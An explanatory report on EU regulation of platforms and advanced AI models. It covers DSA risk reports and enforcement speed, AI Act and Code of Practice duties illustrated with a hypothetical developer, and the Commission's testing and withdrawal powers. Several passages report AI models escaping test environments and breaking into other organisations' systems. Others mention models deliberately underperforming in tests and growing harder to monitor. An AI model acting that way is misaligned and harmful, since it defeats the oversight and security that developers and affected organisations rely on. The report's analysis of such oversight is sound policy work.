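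The 2026 reports show some improvement in what companies look for. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat, for example, added the risks that children under 13 gain access to its app and that criminals recruit minors there. Companies also treat generative AI as a factor in many kinds of harm, whereas most rated it an emerging threat a year earlier. Google added the risks that people use AI while thinking about suicide and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The change on child protection suggests that specific guidance from the Commission can alter what companies assess, at least in their reports.

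Even so, X's 2026 report has a large gap. X acknowledges in it that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce but, according to Scott and Jahangir, mostly describes this as a risk from content made elsewhere. X wrote the report after the Grok scandal, during the Commission's investigation. It may be reluctant to admit publicly that Grok belongs in the assessment, because the Commission could use the admission against it.

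Another difficulty is that companies often report their own activity rather than its results. In its 2026 report, TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Without knowing how many AI-generated videos users posted, nobody can tell whether TikTok caught nearly all of them or a small share. Liberties and EPD found the same lack of evidence about results in earlier reports.

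The audits have had mixed effects. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. So an auditor can reach an unwelcome conclusion about the company that pays it, but Pornhub had not changed its position a year after the first negative rating.

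Scott and Jahangir wrote their review before all the 2026 documents were public. Their search tool finds only exact words, so it can miss a risk that a company describes in other terms. They also point out that the documents do not show whether users are safe.

### How quickly has the Commission acted?

The Commission can impose large penalties, but mostly long after the conduct began. It fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026. On 26 October, it backed an action plan in which Temu promised stronger measures against several violations of the DSA, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). That was about five months after the fine, and Temu must still carry out the plan. Scott and Jahangir mention a larger fine of €550 million for another marketplace, AliExpress, over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.

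The Commission also fined X €120 million in late 2025, in a separate case that did not concern Grok, and in July 2026 it accepted the measures X had proposed to correct the breaches, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports.

The speed of the cases over assessments differs widely:

| Case | Proceedings opened | Stage in early December 2026 | Time from opening to latest stage |
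|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | Closed; withdrawal binding since 5 August 2024 | 105 days |
| Grok on X | 26 January 2026 | Under investigation | More than 10 months so far |
| TikTok's For You feed | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | About 2 years and 8 months |
| Meta's scam adverts | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 | About 2 years and 7 months |

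Some of the difference is justified. The Commission could confirm in days that TikTok Lite's report was missing, whereas it needed experts and a large sample to study the For You feed. Companies also have a right to see the evidence and reply. But AI products change quickly. If an investigation of an AI feature took as long as the one into TikTok's feed, the company might have replaced the underlying model several times before the Commission issued even preliminary findings.

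Interim measures could shorten the wait. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that the Commission could order them while the TikTok investigation continues. The Commission threatened to use this power over TikTok Lite and did not have to issue an order. An order on the For You feed would carry more legal and political risk, because it would have to change the core of the product before the Commission had proved its case. X announced its main restriction on Grok before the proceedings began, which may have weakened the argument that the danger was still urgent.

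### Could there be successes that nobody sees?

The cases that reach the Commission are a biased sample, because in most of them something went wrong. If a platform assesses a new function, finds a serious danger and quietly fixes it, there is no scandal and usually no investigation.

Suppose platforms plan 40 major new functions in a year. In one scenario, they assess 38 properly, fix ten of those before launch, and skip the assessment for the other two, which then cause harm. In another, they assess none of the 40 seriously, and two cause visible harm. The DSA would have prevented harm only in the first scenario, but the public would see two scandals in both, so we cannot tell which is closer to the truth by counting scandals.

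Better evidence would be a launch that a platform cancelled, delayed or redesigned because of an ad hoc assessment. The Commission's announcements in the cases above describe no such launch. TikTok withdrew its rewards programme because the Commission intervened, not because TikTok's own assessment had revealed a danger. X restricted Grok amid a public outcry, after authorities in several countries, including France, the UK and India, had begun investigating.

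The lack of a documented success is weak evidence that there have been none. Companies seldom publicize products they abandoned as too dangerous, and ad hoc assessments can take a long time to become public. Even a published assessment might describe only the final design, so readers could not tell what the company had changed. Showing that the assessment caused a change would require a dated earlier design or testimony from the people involved.

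A later launch in Europe is not enough to show that the DSA stopped a harmful one. Worries about the DSA may have led Meta to release its Imagine image generator outside Europe first, but data protection law, language support or ordinary commercial planning could equally explain the delay.

Some evidence suggests that the Act is not a strong deterrent. When the TikTok Lite case ended in August 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, said that the decision sent "a clear message to the entire social media industry". Almost 17 months later, X launched the Grok image feature, apparently without the kind of pre-launch risk assessment at issue in the TikTok case. One company's conduct does not show how others responded, and X may be unusually willing to defy regulators.

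The Commission can best answer this question because platforms must send it their ad hoc reports. It could publish how many reports it receives each year, how long before launch they arrive, and how often companies changed the function after the assessment. These figures would need careful interpretation, since a company could plan an unsafe version in order to take credit for improving it. But they would show whether platforms use the assessments to make decisions or write them after deciding.

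## What must a developer do before release under the AI Act?

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the Commission, test their models and reduce the dangers they find. They do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission can learn that such a model is coming before training begins, but it may not see full test results until release day or up to three weeks later, even if the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

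Tarnholm, a hypothetical company that has signed the Code, plans to release a language model in the EU in September 2027. The model will have 500 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), and Tarnholm will train it on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Does the model pose systemic risk?

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, Tarnholm's model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute, or if the Commission designates it. Tarnholm can estimate its compute with a formula from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

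training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25

The 6 comes from training, where for each token the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, Tarnholm should count only the active ones.

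The company can check the result against its hardware. Suppose it uses 10,000 chips for 70 days, and each chip averages half its maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying these figures also gives about 3 × 10^25. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be as low as 2.1 × 10^25, which is still about twice the threshold.

The total must include the computing power used for fine-tuning, which is further training to shape the model's behaviour, and for generating private training data. Tarnholm may leave out failed experiments and safety tests. The exclusion for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is more important. Another company that distilled Tarnholm's model would not have to count the 3 × 10^25 operations that went into the original, so the small model could gain much of the original's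 skill and still stay below the threshold.

The Commission could then designate the small model under Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Recital 111 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Unlike the compute threshold, which applies automatically, designation requires a decision about each model.

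The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note prioritised reviewing the 10^25 threshold in 2026 but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. The version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still has that threshold.

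### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Tarnholm must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. Because companies reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main training run starts. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 3.0 × 10^25, and explain the method.

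Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, Tarnholm may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. Its best argument would be that the model will fall well short of the most advanced ones. If the leading models of 2027 used 100 times as much compute and scored far higher on standard tests, Tarnholm could submit forecasts of its own model's scores, and the Commission would compare them with the state of the art at the time.

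Tarnholm has the burden of proof, and it cannot rely on planned safeguards. In the European Commission's view, a dangerous model with a good filter still poses systemic risk under the AI Act, and the filter is one way to reduce that risk. Objecting does not suspend the company's duties. If the Commission accepts the objection, the extra duties end when it informs Tarnholm. If the Commission rejects it, the duties have applied since the model met the condition for classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision, so Tarnholm would be unwise to postpone its safety work while it waits.

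A company whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of these models, while protecting trade secrets. The public might therefore learn of a model's classification, though the law sets no deadline for this.

### What does the Act itself require?

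All providers of general-purpose models have four basic duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- tell companies that want to build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

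Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before release. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk under the AI Act.

Article 53 does not require developers to assess harm to society. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, complete the required paperwork and release the model without assessing whether it helps people build weapons, unless the Commission had designated the model as posing systemic risk.

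artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the heavier duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. Tarnholm must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its data centres against attack.

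Article 55 sets no deadline for the first evaluation. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, concludes that developers must evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. The European Commission notes that the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before release, but that the duty to assess systemic risk expressly covers risks from development. The law therefore includes pre-market checks for these models, although Article 55 leaves their content and timing very open.

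A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has extra time, until 2 August 2027, to comply. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model. On that reading, a company could release a much-improved chatbot in early 2027 and still benefit from the later deadline if the chatbot was built on a model from 2024.

### Setting the limits in advance

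The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the details that Article 55 omits. Its safety and security chapter sets out ten commitments for companies that choose to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

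Tarnholm must first write a Safety and Security Framework explaining how the company will assess risks and decide which ones are acceptable. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example that any company may copy. In the framework, Tarnholm must define measurable levels of danger, called risk tiers, outline the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when its models will reach higher tiers.

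For biological weapons, Tarnholm might ask novices to plan harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. It could define a tier as the point at which novices using the model complete twice as many tasks as novices using only a search engine. The Code does not prescribe this test or the factor of two, so Tarnholm must choose and justify both.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office the full text within five business days. A company that notifies the Commission before training therefore has to set its limits before it knows how the model will perform. It may change them later, and could be tempted to relax a limit that the model has exceeded, but it would have to record the reason and show the AI Office the new version within five business days.

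### Finding and measuring the risks

Tarnholm next has to identify the risks. Samwald and colleagues name four that every signatory must examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on a power grid.
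- **Harmful manipulation:** the model changes the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers through deception or targeted persuasion.

Tarnholm must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but these count only if they meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It applies that definition itself, so two companies with similar models could list different risks beyond the four named ones.

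For each risk on its list, the company must describe how the harm could happen, gather outside information such as research and past incidents, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or just a label such as "moderate". A label is easier to defend when there is little evidence, and harder for the AI Office to prove wrong.

The rules for testing are stricter. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least the skill and tools of a realistic attacker. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly in tests. They need enough time and suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate. That figure is an example, not a fixed minimum, so a company with good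 reasons could defend a shorter test.

Qualified evaluators who are independent of the company must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no change that would materially increase the risk. This exception suits a cheaper version of an existing model better than a new flagship.

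The earlier model must have completed the Code's full process or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. In the second case, it may never have had an outside evaluation. The company must have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable, but this gives less assurance than a test would.

The second exception applies if the company cannot find qualified outside evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It may then release the model without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission acknowledges that the field of outside evaluators is still developing, so shortages are plausible.

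### Deciding whether to release

Tarnholm may proceed only if it finds each systemic risk, and all of them together, acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that users manage to get around. Suppose it decides to act once novices with the model complete 1.5 times as many tasks as the search-engine group, well before the tier at 2. In the first round of tests, the search-engine group completes 20% of the tasks and the group with the model 34%:

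34% ÷ 20% = 1.7

The model is below the tier but inside the safety margin. Tarnholm therefore has to delay or restrict the release, add safeguards and assess the risk again. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to customers whose identity it has checked. It chooses a filter that blocks detailed help with dangerous laboratory work. In the second round, testers try to get past the filter, and the group with the model completes 22% of the tasks. The ratio falls to 1.1, and Tarnholm judges the risk acceptable.

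The safeguards must suit the form of release. A filter on Tarnholm's own servers would do little for a downloadable model.

Tarnholm must also protect the model from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. Its security must withstand dishonest employees and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Samwald and colleagues exempt models less capable than one anybody can already download.

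The Code also covers responsibility inside the company. Tarnholm can comply by having a senior executive monitor how it manages risk, as long as that person does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that, of these rules, the division of responsibilities needs the most clarification. Like the head of compliance under the DSA, this executive has no guaranteed veto over release. The outside evaluators have none either, though Tarnholm must tell the AI Office whether and how their findings influenced the release decision.

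### The Model Report

Tarnholm must explain its decision in a Model Report. The report describes the model, the risks, the tests and the safeguards, and justifies in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. Tarnholm must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For each relevant test, it includes at least five randomly chosen examples of test inputs and the model's outputs. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering answers, although five examples may easily miss a rare failure. Tarnholm also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality.

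A signatory must create the report before release and give the AI Office access to it "by the time they place a model on the market". The report may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the decision to release the model and describe any developments that change the wider risks from AI, but it need not contain the full test results or the outside evaluators' reports. If Tarnholm delivered its full report late, people could already be using the model when officials had read why Tarnholm considers it safe but did not yet have most of the evidence.

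The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks under the AI Act. They may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for publication.

### From training plan to release

The calendar below combines the deadlines in the AI Act and the Code. Tarnholm chooses the dates for training, testing and release, and takes the full time allowed for each formal step.

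| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who outside Tarnholm sees something? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Tarnholm approves the training plan and estimates the compute | Nobody |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission | The Commission sees the estimate and the method |
| 1 February | Training starts, and a public call for evaluators opens for 20 business days | Readers of the call learn that a model is coming |
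| 22 February | Last day to approve the framework | Nobody |
| 24 February | Training passes 10^25 operations | Nobody |
| 1 March | Last day to share the framework | The AI Office sees the risk tiers and planned safeguards |
| 12 April | The main training run ends and fine-tuning begins | Nobody |
| 31 May to 25 June | First full round of tests | Outside evaluators see the model |
| 30 June | Tarnholm finds the biological risk unacceptable and starts work on a filter | Nobody |
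| 2 to 27 August | Second round of tests | Outside evaluators see the model with its filter |
| 1 September | Tarnholm finds the risks acceptable | Nobody |
| 6 September | Release | The AI Office sees the Model Report or an interim version; customers see the model and its documentation; the public sees the summary of training content |
| 27 September | Last day for a delayed Model Report | The AI Office sees the full test results |

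The AI Office has 32 weeks' notice of the release, but the Code does not require Tarnholm to tell it about the failed test in June. Officials may still learn of the failure before the filter reaches the public, because they encourage companies to talk to them informally during training and have formal powers to request information. Otherwise, they might first read about it afterwards.

The European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. If Tarnholm let the new model run its customer support in July, that might legally count as releasing the model, two months before the planned launch. The Model Report would then be due in July.

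The duties continue after release. If Tarnholm deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines its safety case, for instance by giving it powerful new tools, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report before offering the new version. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. It must also report a serious incident within two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it contributed to a death.

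### Who has signed the safety chapter?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole Code, including the safety chapter, when the European Commission (2025) published its list of signatories in early August 2025. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it could harm AI innovation in Europe. No Chinese developer was on the list. Companies can join later, so the list may have changed since.

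Developers who sign the Code promise to follow a process, and Grok shows why that may not be enough. The Code's safety chapter mentions sexual abuse images of children and intimate images made without consent among the examples that signatories should consider when they look for risks. Less than five months after xAI signed, X's users were making large numbers of such images with Grok. Under the Code, xAI could decide for itself whether this danger met the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

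Companies that have not signed the Code still have to comply with Articles 53 and 55. They must prove compliance by "alternative adequate means", and the European Commission judges whether those means are adequate. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code and explain any gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can expect the Commission to concentrate on whether they keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine because of those commitments. But following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law.

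If Tarnholm had not signed, it would still have to notify the Commission by 25 January. It would have no deadlines for the framework or the Model Report and would not be required to use outside evaluators, because none of these is in Article 55. Under the guidelines, which do not bind providers, non-signatories are expected to report their safety measures to the AI Office, but not necessarily before release.

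### How close does this come to official approval?

For models with systemic risk, the AI Act requires a self-assessment and early notice to the Commission. The Code adds a report to the AI Office around the time of release and, in most cases, an outside evaluation before release. These additions make it harder for a company to ignore an obvious danger, because the company has to set limits in advance, let others test the model and defend its conclusion in writing.

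Neither the Act nor the Code generally requires a developer to wait for a regulator before releasing a model, and the AI Office does not have to read the Model Report before launch. The Code forbids a signatory to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the signatory judges this using limits it has chosen. It must also state in its framework whether governments have any influence on its decision to proceed, and it may answer that they have none.

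## Can EU authorities test a model or block its release?

The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose AI model, test the model and tell its provider to withdraw it. Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can use these powers before a model is released. Either way, the AI Act does not require a provider to delay a release while officials examine the model.

### What can the Commission demand?

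The Commission will usually start by asking for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. It could ask Tarnholm, the hypothetical developer planning a release in September 2027, for the results of the failed biology test in June. Article 91 mentions only requests to the provider, so it doesn't give the Commission power to question, say, a cloud company that rents Tarnholm its chips. Under the DSA, the Commission can also question other businesses that may know about a breach.

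The AI Office can also test the model itself, on either of two grounds set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may check whether the provider complies with the AI Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, as the Act defines them, from a model classified as posing them, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

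*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to everything the provider's own employees can use, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). With the weights, testers could remove the safeguards and see what the model does without them. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests. Otherwise Tarnholm could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

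The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. If Tarnholm's turnover is €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The DSA would allow twice that, but it limits fines for withholding information to 1%. The AI Act applies its full maximum even to a company that withholds a document or refuses access. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

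### Can the Commission test a model before release?

The day after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". Article 92 of the AI Act does not mention release, so the claim depends on whether the Act already applies to an unreleased model.

There is a reasonable argument that it does. Tarnholm must notify the Commission in January 2027, before training starts, and it would be odd if the Act required this notice but treated the model as outside its scope until September. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research. On a strict reading, Tarnholm must notify the Commission even though there is no "general-purpose AI model" to test yet.

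The Commission has a better case for testing an unreleased version if an earlier version from the same main training run is already on the market, because the Commission treats both versions as one model. If Tarnholm later built a more autonomous version from its 2027 model, the Commission could argue that it was testing a model it already supervised, even if nobody outside the company had used the new version.

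Time is the larger obstacle. The AI Office would have five days between Tarnholm's final decision and the release to consult the Board, request access, give Tarnholm time to provide it and run the tests. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for such tests. The AI Office could realistically finish before the release only if it started months earlier, for example after receiving Tarnholm's safety framework on 1 March. Even then, Tarnholm could launch before the tests were finished.

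### Can the Commission keep a model off the market?

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measures:

- steps to comply with the basic duties of all providers, such as documentation;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, in the AI Act's sense, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- a restriction on the model's availability, its withdrawal or its recall.

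Oddly, the condition about an evaluation applies to safeguards but not to withdrawal, the harsher measure. The Commission would still have to show that a withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate", which would be hard without good evidence. A "request" is also stronger than it sounds, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

A provider can avoid such a request by offering its own safeguards. If Tarnholm promised to limit the model's biology functions to verified laboratories, the Commission could make that promise binding and close the matter, much as it did with TikTok Lite under the DSA.

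Withdrawal and recall apply to models that are already available. A restriction could arguably apply to a model that is about to launch, but the clearest power to stop a launch is in the implementing regulation of July 2026. It allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available". The Commission may do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

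A breach before launch is easier to find under the AI Act than under the DSA, because some of the AI Act's duties apply earlier. Suppose a whistleblower tells the AI Office on 3 September that Tarnholm never notified the office of the model, and that the biology filter does not work. The missing notification would already be an infringement, and the broken filter could make the case urgent. The Commission could then order Tarnholm not to launch on 6 September. An order would be much harder to justify if Tarnholm had met every deadline and officials merely doubted its conclusions.

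The power to order interim measures may also be open to legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention such measures, and the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that Parliament and Council never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation merely lets it do so in an emergency. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to base a fine on the underlying infringement.

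A 2026 amendment gives the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). With some exceptions, the AI Office will also be responsible for these systems' conformity assessments, which check whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. If Tarnholm built a recruitment tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the tool. This does not give the AI Office a similar role for the underlying model.

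### Does the law cover a model that only its developer uses?

This question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

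At first sight, the AI Act's wording favours the companies. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes research aimed at a product, so the tests need not be pure science. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also describes research, development and prototyping before release as outside the Act. On this reading, a model that escapes during a test is still being tested, so the company must obey other EU laws but not the AI Act.

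Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which could include a trial with real customers. An escape fits that description less well, because the developer meant to keep the model inside a test environment.

The opposing argument is that research ends when a company starts using the system it built. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) read Article 2(8) as exempting only work done before internal use, because a company can put an AI system into service "for own use". Andrš likewise argues that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope".

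This argument has a gap, because the Act applies to AI systems once a company puts them into service but to models only once a company places them on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers two ways to close it. One is to read "placing on the market" as including a company's use of a model in its own business. The Commission's guidelines give some support to this reading, since their examples of placing on the market include a model used for internal processes, but Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words.

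Pistillo finds the other route more persuasive. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs tools, permissions and an interface, and these make it part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If Tarnholm gave its engineers a coding agent based on the new model in May, the model would legally be on the market four months before any customer saw it.

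Tarnholm could hardly rely on the exemption for purely internal uses, because the Commission's 2025 Q&A does not extend it to the most advanced models.

Tarnholm could instead invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo separates science from product development by the scale and purpose of the work, a test borrowed from EU chemicals law. A small model trained only to study how deception arises would probably be exempt, but one that helps engineers train the next product more cheaply would not. Pistillo accepts that the distinction is unclear, because discoveries about training can end up in products and some pure science is done on a huge scale, such as the experiments at CERN.

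Tarnholm's options show where the arguments are strongest:

| What Tarnholm does before release | Why the AI Act might apply | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model in a closed environment | The duty to assess systemic risk covers risks from development | Article 2(8) exempts testing |
| Gives its engineers a coding agent based on the model | Tarnholm has put a system containing the model into service | The agent is a purely internal tool for research and development |
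| Lets the model answer customers' questions | The model is essential to a service for others | Tarnholm could call it a trial, but Article 2(8) does not exempt real-world testing |
| Trains a separate small model solely to study deception | Its findings might later improve a product | Article 2(6) exempts purely scientific research |

Location adds another uncertainty, because most of these arguments apply only if the company makes the system available in the EU, or uses it or its output there. An American developer that used a model only at its California headquarters would have a stronger defence than one that shared it with staff in Dublin.

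Pistillo also argues from the law's purpose. If the Act covered internal AI systems but not those containing general-purpose models, it would regulate weaker tools and leave the most powerful ones unregulated. This is a good reason to prefer the broader reading where the text is ambiguous. But Article 2(8) expressly exempts testing, so the case for coverage is much stronger for everyday internal use than for a genuine test.

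The latest amendment to the Act, the law of 8 July 2026, did not settle the matter. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes other parts of Article 2 but leaves both research exemptions as they were. Parliament and Council negotiated the amendment before the summer's incidents tested those exemptions, so the lack of a change is weak evidence of how they would want to treat such cases.

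### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

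Other accounts place the start of enforcement later, because officials did not discuss the requests in detail until October. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later, she said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes both speeches and a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to Euronews, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

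Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests about the incidents to October. Both dates can be right if the AI Office sent general questions to many providers in August and specific ones to OpenAI and Anthropic later. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the Commission does not appear to have published the requests.

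In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. This was still the case when Stanciuc's article appeared on 6 December. The Commission can gather information without opening the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine, so the October headlines describing an EU investigation did not mean that such proceedings had begun.

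The outcome of these cases could depend on the research exemption. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument could let the Commission avoid the exemption by focusing on whether the companies properly assessed the dangers of developing their models, rather than on the tests themselves. The companies could answer that a duty to assess development risks cannot cover activities that Article 2(8) excludes. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice may have to choose between these readings.

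The Commission generally has five years to fine a provider, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. This keeps difficult cases from expiring, but it also allows the slow pace of some investigations under the DSA.

### Can the AI Office check what companies tell it?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, and over 40 of them work in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figures come from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament in June 2026. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

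That is enough to read reports and question companies closely, but not to repeat all their tests. If the AI Office examined one model for the Code's four named risks, with five people on each risk for 20 business days, the work would occupy 20 people, or about half the safety unit, for a month. Several developers might release major models in the same month, and the unit has other duties. Testing also requires money for computing power, and Pisonero Hernández's report of Virkkunen's reply gives no budget for it.

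EU authorities can get help from the scientific panel, whose 60 outside experts include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code. The European Commission lists model evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of training compute among the members' fields. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, and can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission can also appoint members directly, without a public call, to carry out an evaluation. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has separately appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

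Independent experts may be harder to find than qualified ones, because the people who know most about testing advanced models have often worked with the companies that build them. When judging independence, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It could exclude some of the best evaluators if it is strict about these ties, but being lenient would give the provider grounds to object.

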